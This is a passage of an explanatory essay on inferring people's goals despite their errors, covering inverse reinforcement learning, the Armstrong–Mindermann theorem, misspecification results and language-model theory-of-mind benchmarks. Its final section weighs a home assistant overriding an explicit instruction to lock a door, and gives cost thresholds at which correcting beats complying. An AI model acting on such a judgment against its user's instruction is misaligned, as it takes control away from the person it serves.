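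The rankings don't have to be perfect. When online workers compared pairs of videos, their majority choices matched the true scores between 59% and 88% of the time, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. Brown and colleagues also tried ranking a learner's attempts by when they happened, on the assumption that later ones were better. A simulated running robot whose best demonstration covered a distance of 12.5 reached 51.4 with this ranking and 46.9 with the true one. But a four-legged robot whose best demonstration covered 54.6 reached only 1.3 with the time-based ranking and 7.3 with the true one.

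To get more training examples, T-REX usually compares short clips and labels the clip from the better attempt as better. So if a throw has a perfect run-up but a bad release, clips of the run-up are also labeled worse than clips from better throws.

### Recent work on failed demonstrations

Robot datasets still contain mostly successes, according to the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026). Researchers often discard failures or label them only coarsely. The label "failed" alone doesn't show whether the robot misjudged where an object was, planned badly, lost its grip or pressed too hard.

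Some newer methods try to find the point where an attempt went wrong. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) argues that earlier methods wasted the good behaviour in failed attempts by learning to avoid every step. Its own method, CHALIDE, learns to avoid only the points where it detects a departure from a successful strategy, and it learns from the rest of the attempt.

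Success may become impossible long before an attempt visibly fails. *Learning Better Rewards by Understanding Failure Over Time* calls the states after that point trap states. The agent that wasted its only key in the gem puzzle was in a trap state, though it could still walk around. The paper's method, TW-CRL, uses the timing of states in successful and failed demonstrations to learn which states lead to success or failure. It beat existing methods on eight benchmarks.

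Other methods learn from failures without any successful demonstrations. Wu and Cao (2025), in *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, train a network to measure how much an agent's behaviour differs from past failures, then reward the agent for being different. This performed competitively with existing methods. The agents also get an occasional reward from the task itself, so they can tell when they have succeeded. Without any such guidance, the search would be hopeless, because each failure would rule out little more than one wrong attempt.

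Robots can also learn from their own failures. *Failing Forward* (2026) works with models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. The model attempts tasks, and its failures train a second action generator alongside the one that learns from successes. The robot then uses the failures as a guide to what to avoid. This raised success rates on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, including long ones. However, a robot's own failures are evidence of where it goes wrong, not of what the person instructing it wanted.

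Human failures can reveal something about the intended goal, but not all of them are worth learning from. *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (2026) selects useful ones by comparing a neural network's attention across demonstrations. The researchers have yet to extend the method to real robots.

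## Whether goals and errors can be told apart

Every observer in the examples so far started with an assumption about how people go wrong. One assumed that the chess player had missed the refutation, and another that the woman's throws were equally likely to miss the basket on either side. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether an observer without such assumptions could learn both a person's goals and their errors just by watching. They proved that this is impossible, however long the observer watches.

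### One policy, many explanations

Suppose a man takes his keys on ordinary mornings but leaves them on the kitchen table whenever the phone rings as he is going out. That is his policy, and the observer already knows it perfectly. The observer now wants to split it into a reward function and a planner. At least four pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward function | Leaving the keys when the phone rings |
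|---|---|---|
| Rational: always picks the action with the highest reward | R: 1 for taking the keys on ordinary mornings, 1 for leaving them when the phone rings, 0 otherwise | is what he wanted |
| Anti-rational: always picks the action with the lowest reward | −R: −1 wherever R has 1, 0 otherwise | is a mistake, and so is taking them on other days |
| Indifferent: follows the same policy whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | makes no difference to him |
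| Distractible: picks the highest reward, but walks out without the keys if the phone rings | 1 for taking the keys on any morning, 0 for leaving them | is a mistake |

Armstrong and Mindermann show how to build the first three pairs for any policy. Most people would choose the fourth, but all four predict exactly the same behaviour.

More generally, the theorem shows that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the policy anyway. The man's behavior could therefore fit even a goal of flooding his kitchen, if he were extremely bad at pursuing it.

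A machine designed to help him would have no basis for deciding how. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017), which implies that whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its performance at least half as bad as the worst possible. Suppose the man gains 1 from one of two options and loses 1 from the other. Compared with the right choice, the wrong one leaves him 2 worse off, and a coin toss leaves him 1 worse off on average. If the machine can't tell which option he likes, it can't guarantee anything better than the coin toss.

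### Why more data and simpler theories don't help

Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change what a person prefers. Watching the same person in new environments can resolve other cases, and Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to determine the rewards up to a constant. But that proof assumes that the observer knows how the person plans. If the planner is also unknown, the observer can reverse both the planner and the reward function, and the predicted behavior will stay the same in every environment.

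Scientists also encounter theories that no data can tell apart, and they usually choose the simplest. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Physicists can ignore the angels because both theories give the same predictions. With preferences, the choice matters even though the predictions are the same, because a machine that served R would do the opposite of one that served −R.

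Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether simplicity could identify the right pair, measuring a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Running the planner on the reward function in any pair that fits produces the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The first three pairs in the table can each be described with the policy and a line or two of code, so they are about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

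The fourth pair has to specify which actions are mistakes. This can be done briefly for the man with the keys, but a real person would need a very long description. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Ariely and colleagues (2004) in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of human error would have to include this effect, its exact size, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Slovic and Tversky (1974) asked which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, people gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

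Armstrong and Mindermann present this part as a conjecture, since nobody can write down the true pair and measure its length. The result also depends on the programming language, because someone could invent a language that expresses the true pair in a single character. So they consider only languages in which basic operations, such as finding the largest number in a list, take little code.

Their argument about reversed goals doesn't depend on the conjecture. If the observer replaces "highest" with "lowest" in the fourth pair and puts a minus sign in front of every reward, the program stays about the same length. The observer therefore can't use simplicity to tell what the man wants from its exact opposite.

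One conference reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper noted that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the result about the machine's worst case, and considered the simplicity argument the main new contribution. The reviewer also complained that the submitted version simply assumed that the true pair adds a lot of information to the policy, but found Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation convincing. Another reviewer objected that a paper about human irrationality contained no experiments with humans.

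To choose between the pairs, the observer needs a normative assumption, which is an assumption about the reward function or the planner that observation alone can't supply, such as which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that facts about what is can't establish what ought to be. The theorem also applies to human observers, yet people often agree about who is being irrational, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share many normative assumptions.

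### Kasparov and the obvious choice

Russell, who used Lee Sedol's losing moves to show that players are not perfectly rational, is much less troubled by the theorem. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, he was asked about Armstrong's work and agreed that people are irrational, but denied that this makes it fundamentally impossible to learn their preferences from their behaviour.

Russell's example was Garry Kasparov, who smiled and shook his fists when he won and was angry with himself when he lost. Kasparov could logically have wanted to lose every game he ever played, but only if his decision-making was so backwards that he kept finding excellent moves by mistake. Winning would also have made him miserable, and his attempts to show it would have come out as jumping up and down.

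Russell traces this kind of reversal to the philosopher Donald Davidson, who called the problem radical interpretation. Davidson asked how anyone could interpret a stranger's words and beliefs from scratch, and argued that the interpreter must start by assuming the stranger is mostly rational and mostly right. Russell's own solution is similar.

Suppose Kasparov can checkmate his opponent in one obvious move. If he resigned every time he was in this position, it would make no sense to claim that he wanted to win. Likewise, a player who always takes the obvious win can't meaningfully be said to want to lose. Russell thinks that claiming otherwise takes away the meaning of the word "preference". If somebody offered a lump of coal or a $1,000 bill always takes the money, it would be absurd to conclude that they prefer coal but are too stupid to choose it.

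These judgements rest on the assumption that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one, which Russell calls minimal rationality. Economists make a similar assumption when they offer someone two pizzas and infer that the person prefers the one they pick. The observer starts with easy choices like these and uses them to interpret harder ones. Once the observer has inferred from Kasparov's obvious checkmates that he wants to win, they can treat his losing moves in complicated positions as errors.

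Minimal rationality rules out the anti-rational planner in the table, which makes the worst choice every time. It is less useful for distinguishing the rational man, who wants to leave his keys behind when the phone rings, from the distractible one. Taking your keys when you go out is a very obvious choice, so an observer might conclude that the man left them on purpose. If he later comes home, rattles the handle and calls a locksmith, those are also obvious choices, and they suggest that he wanted to get in. The word "generally" allows the observer to treat leaving the keys as an exception, but the observer still has to decide which choice was the exception.

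A commenter on Armstrong's post about the angels describes someone who drinks coffee every morning and has never tried heroin. An observer might decide that the coffee is a mistake, because the person would rather not drink it but can't wake up without it. Another might decide that avoiding heroin is the mistake, because the person would want more after trying it. Both theories can fit everything the person does. An observer relying on minimal rationality would take both choices at face value, which is surely right about the heroin but may be wrong about the coffee.

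Russell accepts that some behaviour may be ambiguous and that human thinking is still largely a mystery. In Russell's view, the biggest departure from rationality is that people never consider most of what they could do. Someone giving an interview could stop to trade stocks or join a protest, but only thinks about how to answer the next question. An observer has to know which options a person is considering before deciding that one of them was obvious.

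### Losing to a child

In *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*, Armstrong answers Russell by describing times he tried to lose at chess and failed. He agrees that it would be ridiculous to think Kasparov was trying to lose when he beat the computer Deep Blue in a game in 1997. But when Armstrong used to play against his young daughter, he sometimes wanted her to win, to give her confidence. He didn't want to make it too easy, so he set up chances for her instead of simply throwing the game. Sometimes she missed the obvious trick, and he won.

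An observer who looked only at the board would see a player who passed up easy ways to lose and then won. If the player was minimally rational, this would suggest that he wanted to win. To conclude otherwise, the observer would need to know that his opponent was a child, that she was his daughter and that parents like to encourage their children. Armstrong makes the same point with money. Kasparov would play very differently against Deep Blue for $700,000 than against a young daughter for 700,000 Monopoly dollars, but both kinds of money are coloured paper, and nothing in the physical world makes one more valuable than the other.

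Russell could reply that Armstrong's choices were sensible for someone who wanted his daughter to feel that she had earned a win. This preserves minimal rationality, but only if the observer has thought of that goal. An observer who considers only "wants to win" and "wants to lose" will infer the wrong goal however carefully they study the moves.

Both accept that people make systematic errors, that completely reversed goals could produce the same behaviour, and that an observer has to assume something to rule those goals out. Minimal rationality is itself a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because a backwards Kasparov would play the same games as the real one. Russell did not think that they radically disagreed, and suggested that their difference might be one of emphasis.

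Russell and Armstrong differ on how much of the problem remains. Russell isn't worried, because people infer each other's preferences reasonably well all the time. Armstrong stresses that people do this with a great deal of background knowledge, which a machine would first have to acquire, and suggests language models as one source.

Russell is also right that a total reversal may be less of a rival theory than it looks. Engineers often design machines to minimise a loss instead of maximising a reward, so a planner that always picks the lowest number, paired with −R, could be the same rational man described in terms of losses. But this applies only to total reversals. The rational man and the distractible man want different things on the mornings when the phone rings, however we describe them. A helpful machine should leave the rational man alone on those mornings but remind the distractible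 man about his keys.

### Why the error model matters most

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues that modelling human mistakes is the hardest and most important part of inferring goals. In what he calls the "easy goal inference problem", an observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considers even this version, with every practical obstacle removed, wide open.

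A machine with a model that predicted people perfectly could copy them, including their mistakes. To do better than the people it learns from, it needs an error model, which specifies the parts of their behaviour to leave out. Ordinary machine learning can't find the right error model by selecting for accurate predictions, because all four explanations of the man with the keys predict equally well.

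Christiano doubts that a list of human imperfections would be easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. Biology is unlikely to help, because if the human brain is optimising anything, it is most likely reproductive success, which few people would want a machine to pursue on their behalf. Simple error models have been good enough for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but Christiano doesn't expect them to work for designing a city or running a company.

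### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

Some wrong assumptions about error do no damage. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which ones still let an observer with unlimited data reach the right conclusion. An observer who assumes that people always choose the best action has no guarantee of reaching the right conclusion if people ever do otherwise.

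The Boltzmann rule works under looser conditions. An observer who uses it will still learn a reward function with the right best policies, provided that in every situation real people choose the best actions more often than any others and have some chance of choosing each of the rest. How their errors are spread among the worse actions doesn't matter.

Slips of the hand usually meet this condition, since people seldom slip more often than they succeed. The limited-foresight chess player doesn't meet it, because they are most likely to play the losing move. Neither does the woman with the swapped wires, who usually presses the wrong button. This is why the Boltzmann rule works for inferring goals from clumsy actions but goes wrong when people act on false beliefs or short-sighted plans.

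An observer may also want to know how the person would rank all the policies that fall short of the best. The only error the observer can make in the Boltzmann rule and still infer this ranking is a wrong value of β, which rescales the rewards but leaves the ranking unchanged. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on the same fact. Its guarantees also hold, with some bias, under other errors in the model, as long as a reward function close to the true one would explain the person's behaviour.

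### When the model is nearly right

No observer will have a perfect model of human error, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that even a nearly correct model can lead the observer to infer goals that are far from correct. Suppose people who like cool rooms are unusually likely to set a heating dial to exactly 21.374 degrees. A model that leaves out this habit will be almost perfect, because hardly anyone chooses that exact setting. But an observer who uses the model and sees someone choose it will conclude that the person likes warm rooms.

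When people can choose from a continuous range of actions, then for any model and any set of observations, a person can exist whose behaviour is as close to the model as you like, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the person's departures from the model would have to coincide exactly with what the observer saw.

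They also proved a more encouraging result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average error in the model

The model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over the situations the person gets into. This divergence is a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. The number c measures how sharply each action distinguishes between nearby reward functions, and the guarantee is weak if c is small.

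This result requires that a single reward function fit the data best, which sets aside the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described. It also requires a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation task can violate this condition.

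They tested the idea on simulated people who overestimated their control over events, undervalued later rewards, or were still learning the task. The errors in the inferred rewards grew smoothly with the errors in the model.

They also collected games of Lunar Lander from ten people, with the landing pad in different places, and tested how well an observer could infer its location. The players didn't allow properly for gravity, so they tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer who assumed they were expert pilots would presumably look for the pad too close to the crash. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and blended it in different proportions with a near-perfect pilot to create a series of models. The closer the model was to the human players, the more accurately it located the pad.

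This is some of the best evidence that improving an error model helps, but the test was easy because the observer had only one number to find and every improvement moved the model straight towards the right answer. A psychologist who adds one bias at a time can't be sure that each addition will do the same. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, wrongly assuming that errors were random harmed inference far more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did.

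### Small errors with large effects

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion than Hong and colleagues, partly because it measured errors differently. Suppose one person values tea at 0.01 and coffee at 0, and another values coffee at 0.01 and tea at 0. Their preferences are opposite, but Hong and colleagues' measure would count the two reward functions as close because the numbers are almost the same. Skalse and Abate instead used a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and can be as large as 1.

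With this measure, they proved that if a model's predictions change smoothly with the reward, as the Boltzmann rule's do, even a tiny difference between the model and real behaviour can lead to an almost completely wrong reward function. For example, if β is 1, the tea drinker chooses tea 50.25% of the time and the coffee drinker 49.75%, so an error of half a percentage point is enough to mistake one for the other. Neither would mind the mistake very much, though, because they hardly care which drink they get.

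Skalse and Abate's result about patience is harder to dismiss. Suppose a person counts a unit of reward tomorrow as 0.9 of a unit today. A loan that brings 1,000 units today and costs 1,111 tomorrow is then worth almost nothing, and the person doesn't care whether they take it. An observer who assumes 0.91 instead of 0.9 will value the loan at about −11. The observer then has to invent another reward worth about 11 to explain why the person doesn't avoid the loan. The invented reward grows in proportion to the size of the loan.

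Any error in the discount rate, however small, will ruin the inference for some reward functions. Skalse and Abate assumed in their 2022 paper that a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct ranking of policies, but they later proved that this is not guaranteed. Published estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely.

The same is true of what people expect their actions to do. A bet that wins or loses 1,000 with equal probability is worth nothing on average, but an observer who thinks the person expects to win 51% of the time will value it at 20. The swapped wires in the remote control were a large error of this kind, and the theorem covers arbitrarily small ones. Skalse and Abate also cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that misjudging which options a person is choosing between can be catastrophic. Russell's point that people consider few options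 suggests this error is easy to make.

These theorems describe worst cases, and they don't contradict the bound proved by Hong and colleagues. That bound applies to average errors when behaviour is smooth and the reward is unique. Skalse and Abate object that the reward usually isn't unique and that nobody knows how often behaviour is smooth. They accept that their own distance measure is demanding and that weaker guarantees may be possible. An observer might also avoid the worst cases by ruling out some reward functions in advance, but would have to be sure that the true one wasn't among them.

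### A good fit proves little

A wrong error model can still fit the data well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, a 2025 paper, points out that a popular relative of the Boltzmann rule can explain any policy that gives every action some probability. The reward function inferred with this rule is well defined but may not be the person's own.

In a simple case given by Rawat and Rust, the observer sets the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of its probability. If a man takes his keys on 199 mornings out of 200, taking them gets a reward of about −0.005 and leaving them gets about −5.3. These rewards reproduce his behaviour exactly, and the same method would work whatever he wanted. Economists often avoid the problem by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every situation. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is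 wrong, the model will still fit perfectly but may mispredict what people would do in new circumstances. Some predictions still hold, however, when the data only partly determine the rewards.

Recent work shows how much an observer can learn about people's goals by assuming a model of their errors. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) studies people who choose how much effort to put into learning about their options. In the simplest version of its model, an economist can work out part of what people want from their choices, even if the people have wrong beliefs and the economist doesn't know what those beliefs are. Without knowing the beliefs, though, the economist can recover only some features of the rest of what they want.

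Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied people who are still learning a task. If the observer assumes only that the learner will eventually do about as well as possible, the observer may never find out how the learner ranks the options they have given up. If the observer also assumes that the learner's choices roughly follow the Boltzmann rule, the observer can estimate the rewards, and the accuracy depends on how often the learner visits each state. But the researchers acknowledge that the rule fits learners badly, since it assumes people already know the value of every action.

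*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) addresses this problem in AI systems that learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual method uses one fixed β for every judgement, so the system can learn the judges' biases along with their preferences. The paper proposes varying β so that less trustworthy judgements count for less. Somebody still has to decide which judgements are less trustworthy, and they can't do that from the judgements alone.

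## Learning how people err from data and text

For most of the error models described so far, a researcher wrote a known human failing into the model. An observer can instead learn from examples how people turn goals into actions, including their mistakes. Behaviour alone is consistent with any goal, so the observer still needs some outside assumption, but it can be much weaker than a list of human biases.

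*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An observer who attributes the missed deadline to a weakness for immediate pleasures might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night. A machine with that error model might delete the unfinished paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

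### A planner trained on biased behaviour

Shah and colleagues used a neural network as the planner. It takes a map and a reward for each square, and it gives the probability of each move from each square. The network is differentiable, so a computer can calculate how a small change to any number inside it, or to any reward, would change the predicted moves. This lets an observer who knows the rewards adjust the network until its predicted moves match the person's. Once the network is trained, the observer can keep it fixed and adjust the rewards until the moves match.

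The researchers assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, and they added a different assumption in each of two settings. In the first, the observer knew the rewards in 7,000 tasks, learned the planner from those tasks and then inferred the rewards in another 1,000. In the second, the observer knew no rewards but assumed that people were close to optimal. It first trained the network to imitate 7,000 simulated perfect planners, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 examples of the person's behaviour.

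The six people were simulated too. One planned perfectly and the other five each had a bias. One saw only nearby rewards, one overestimated the chance that its moves would work and one underestimated it. The last two overvalued immediate rewards. One of them walked into temptation and the other took a detour to avoid it, which is also how Alice and Beth differed near the doughnut shop. Each of the six also had a version that made random errors by the Boltzmann rule.

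Shah and colleagues scored an observer by planning the best route for the inferred rewards and measuring what fraction of the maximum true reward that route collected.

| How the observer modelled people | Six people without random errors | Six people with random errors | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on perfect planners | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann-rational planners | 75% | 85% | 80% |
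| Network trained on the person, some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network trained on the person, no rewards known | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact calculation, assuming near-perfect planning | 96% | 48% | 72% |

On average, learning how the person planned worked better than assuming either standard model. But the advantage over assuming perfection came entirely from people who made random errors. Five of the six people in the first column had a systematic bias, and learning it did not help. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because an observer can do well in these mazes just by finding the best square, which even a biased person reveals if they eventually reach it.

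The last row shows how much reward the observer loses by using a neural network. For the perfect planner, an exact calculation led to 98% of the available reward, while the two learned planners led to 87% and 89%. The exact calculation also did better for all five biased people who made no random errors, although its assumption about them was wrong. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, and that better differentiable planners might change this.

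They also tried the second method without first training the network on perfect planners. Planning with the inferred rewards then collected only 3% of the maximum reward. Yet this version was the best at predicting behaviour, correctly predicting 72% of the perfect planner's moves in new mazes with the same rewards, compared with 64% for the version with the initial training. Without that training, nothing made the network separate what the person wanted from how the person planned.

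Nobody could watch a real person complete 7,000 tasks with known goals. An observer could pool data from many people, but would have to assume that they share biases. A less demanding compromise is to keep the Boltzmann rule and learn only β from data. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) found that this improved the inferred rewards even when people had systematic biases, but that overestimating people's rationality could be very harmful. It recommends a separate β for each kind of evidence, since demonstrating a task may be much harder than saying which of two attempts was better.

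### GPT-3 and the queen move

People have also written a great deal about what others want and the mistakes they make. A language model trained on that text might supply the assumptions that behaviour can't provide. Armstrong tested this idea in 2023 with GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI.

In *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences*, Armstrong told GPT-3 that Kasparov was playing Deep Blue for $700,000 and had moved his queen to d3, although d4 would have been better. Asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win, GPT-3 answered that he definitely did, citing the money and the prestige. Armstrong then changed the opponent to a young daughter whom Kasparov was trying to encourage, and kept the move the same. This time GPT-3 answered that it was hard to be certain, but that Kasparov probably cared more about her enjoying the game than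 about winning.

Both answers are sensible, but GPT-3 could have given them without considering the move. Suppose the odds that Kasparov wants to beat Deep Blue are 999 to 1 before he moves, and that he would play a slightly inferior queen move 30% of the time if he wanted to win and 50% of the time if he wanted to lose. The move lowers the odds only to about 600 to 1, so the answer depends almost entirely on the prior. In a harder test, he would give away his queen for nothing. If he would do that once in 1,000 games when trying to win and once in five when trying to lose, the odds would fall to 5 to 1, and a good observer should sound much less certain.

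A commenter got the same results from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with human feedback. Without that training, GPT-3 gave a wide range of creative but unhelpful answers. The normative assumptions may therefore come partly from the people who gave the feedback and the instructions they followed.

Armstrong cautioned that GPT-3 worked only with descriptions of behaviour and goals. A machine that acts in the world also has to connect the words to the right things. It could write well about human flourishing and still attach the wrong meanings to "human" or "flourishing", especially in situations that nobody has written about. Some readers expected this problem to disappear in more capable models, because text reflects the world it describes. One reply warned that a machine with the goal of "human flourishing" could achieve it more easily if the words drifted towards another meaning.

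Language models can also learn an inaccurate account of human error. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared the predictions of models such as GPT-4o with a large set of real human decisions and found that the models predicted more rational choices than people made. When the models inferred something from other people's choices, however, their conclusions were similar to those people draw. An assistant could therefore agree with human observers about what someone wants and share their mistakes.

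### How newer models perform

In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) turned Meltzoff's failed-attempt experiment into 105 multiple-choice questions about written scenes. These questions make up one of 46 tasks in a benchmark of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others want, know and believe. Two human annotators independently chose the same answer for 96% of the failed-attempt questions. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max averaged above 80% across all 46 tasks.

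The written version is easier than the original in one respect. An infant has to see that a hand slipping off a cube is part of an attempt to pull, but a writer who describes the scene has usually made that clear. Models did much worse on questions about what people can see. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on a task about hidden emotions but only 62% on one about whether someone who has not seen something would know about it. An observer who gets that wrong will have trouble recognising a false belief. *Vision Language Models See What You Want But Not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in models that interpret images. They recognised intentions well but were worse at taking another person's visual perspective, and larger models were no better at perspective-taking.

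*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could infer a goal from a list of actions. The tasks included stacking blocks and delivering packages, with an average of about 14 possible goals per problem. The paper compared the models with a conventional program that works out which steps each goal requires and counts how many have occurred. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first or tied for first.

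| Method | 10% of actions shown | 50% shown | All shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting required steps | 45% | 69% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 77% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 45% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 36% | 45% |

GPT-OSS-20B did best with little evidence partly because it named several goals as equally likely. Given a tenth of the actions, it named an average of 4.9 goals, while the conventional program named 1.3. GPT-4o was no better after seeing every action than after seeing a tenth of them, so it seems to have relied on which goals sounded plausible. That would be a serious weakness with a failed attempt, where the observer has to notice the exact step that went wrong. Gusmão and colleagues left out sequences containing incorrect actions, so their scores apply only to people who make no mistakes.

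Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) included failures in *MindPower*. They filmed 590 scenes in simulated homes and asked models what a household robot should do. In 390 scenes, someone had a false belief. For example, Alice leaves an apple on the kitchen table, David puts it in the fridge, and Alice comes back and looks for it. The other 200 required the robot to infer an unstated goal from hints such as searching or repeated failed attempts.

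The robot's response had to include specific actions, such as walking to the fridge, opening it and taking the apple to Alice. GPT-4o's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers each contained 3% of the correct actions, and a small model that the researchers trained for the task reached 15%. Nine trained human participants reached only 26%, so the scoring was strict in matching answers to the reference. In one scene, a man in a wheelchair tried to reach a cup that was too far away. GPT-4o's answer was that he wanted to open the refrigerator, and another model's was that he was hungry. Both answers seem to be based on the kitchen setting and not on the man's reach.

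Models have improved a great deal since then, but an assistant can understand someone's belief and still fail to use it. Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the two abilities separately in *From Belief Inference to Task Action*. In their scheduling task, five people have to fit five meetings into 16 time slots. Moving some existing appointments carries a penalty, and others can't be moved. Two people then learn that one of their movable appointments has become fixed, and only some of the others hear about it. The model reads the whole story. In one version, it reports what each person believes about everybody's calendar. In another, it produces the schedule with the lowest penalty that each person would propose given those beliefs.

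On 91 stories, Claude Opus 5.5 described the beliefs correctly in all 455 cases but produced the best schedule in only 309 (68%). Part of the difficulty was the scheduling itself. On a smaller set of cases, Claude found the best schedule 69% of the time unaided and 84% of the time when the researchers supplied the beliefs in symbolic form. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got every schedule right on that set.

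Most of these schedules reveal little about whether a model took the person's perspective, because the best schedule given the true calendars was usually also the best from the person's point of view. In a larger set of 485 cases, the two differed in only 19. Gemini got all 19 right, while Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol got 10 each.

Outdated beliefs were also difficult to track in the household part of the test, where people moved objects while others were away. Given a description of the events, Claude correctly reported 64% of the beliefs that had become false, GPT-6.1 Sol 88% and Gemini 94%. Such errors matter for goal inference because an observer who forgets that Alice did not see the apple being moved will misread what she is searching for.

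Yin and colleagues tested whether models can predict what someone with a known goal and a particular belief would do. This prediction is the likelihood in Bayes' rule, which an observer needs to infer a goal from a mistaken action. But they did not test whether models could infer an unknown goal.

High scores on such tests can also come from simpler skills. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) used a separate program to help models interpret a story's events and track where everything was. This greatly improved scores on existing benchmarks, which suggests these benchmarks partly measure careful reading. In *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), most of the 16 vision-language models tested could not produce coherent gestures to guide a partner, and models in the partner's role failed to act on the signals they received. A system with a more structured design for reasoning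 about the partner succeeded at both.

### Language models combined with inverse planning

A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed using the language model in the other direction. Text seldom states people's true goals accurately, but it often describes what people do. The observer could therefore ask the model how someone with a given goal would behave, then use Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the behaviour.

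*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) first uses a language model to list hypotheses about what a person prefers and estimate how probable each one is. At every step, the language model describes the situation from the person's point of view and estimates how likely each possible action would be under each hypothesis. Once the person acts, the system updates the probabilities of the hypotheses. The researcher therefore doesn't have to list every goal and action in advance or decide which facts about a situation matter.

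*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) uses a similar method for a robot partner. The person and the robot see the structure they are building from different sides, and the robot doesn't know what the person's side should look like. For each candidate design, a language model predicts what the person would do next, and a second step compares those predictions with what the person has done.

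Other hybrids leave the planning to a conventional program. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (2025) uses neural networks to turn words and images into a symbolic model of the scene, then uses inverse planning to infer the agent's goals. Chen and colleagues divided the work similarly in their study of the shared burrito. This division should avoid the weaknesses found in the tests above. A program can't leave out an action that it has counted, as GPT-4o seems to have done, and a conventional solver would always find the optimal schedule.

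But a hybrid still needs a good error model. If a language model predicts more rational behavior than people show, it will misinterpret their mistakes. If a conventional planner makes the predictions instead, the researcher must again choose by hand which errors it allows for.

### Whether to comply, ask or correct

An assistant that suspects a mistake also has to decide what to do about it. Suppose the man who is going out for a newspaper tells his home assistant to lock the front door behind him, but a camera shows his keys on the kitchen table. The assistant can comply, ask him about the keys, or correct the apparent mistake by leaving the door unlocked.

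Let p be the probability that he is making a mistake. Complying with a mistake costs M, overriding a choice he meant costs O, and asking costs A. If his answer always settles the matter, the expected costs are:

comply: p × M

ask: A

correct: (1 − p) × O

In the first example of the man at his door, the observer was 83% sure he wanted to get back in. Suppose a locksmith costs 100, leaving a departing tenant's flat unlocked costs 40, and the interruption costs 2.

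| Response | Cost if it is a mistake | Cost if he meant it | Expected cost at 83% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 100 | 0 | 83 |
| Ask | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Correct | 0 | 40 | 6.8 |

Asking is the best choice by a wide margin, and with these penalties it remains best as long as p is between 2% and 95%. The assistant should lock the door without comment if p is lower and leave it unlocked if p is higher. If the man were hard to reach and the penalty for asking were more than about 29, asking would never be worthwhile.

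The error model matters here because it determines p. An assistant using the Boltzmann rule from the earlier example would be almost certain that he left his keys on purpose, and would lock him out without asking.

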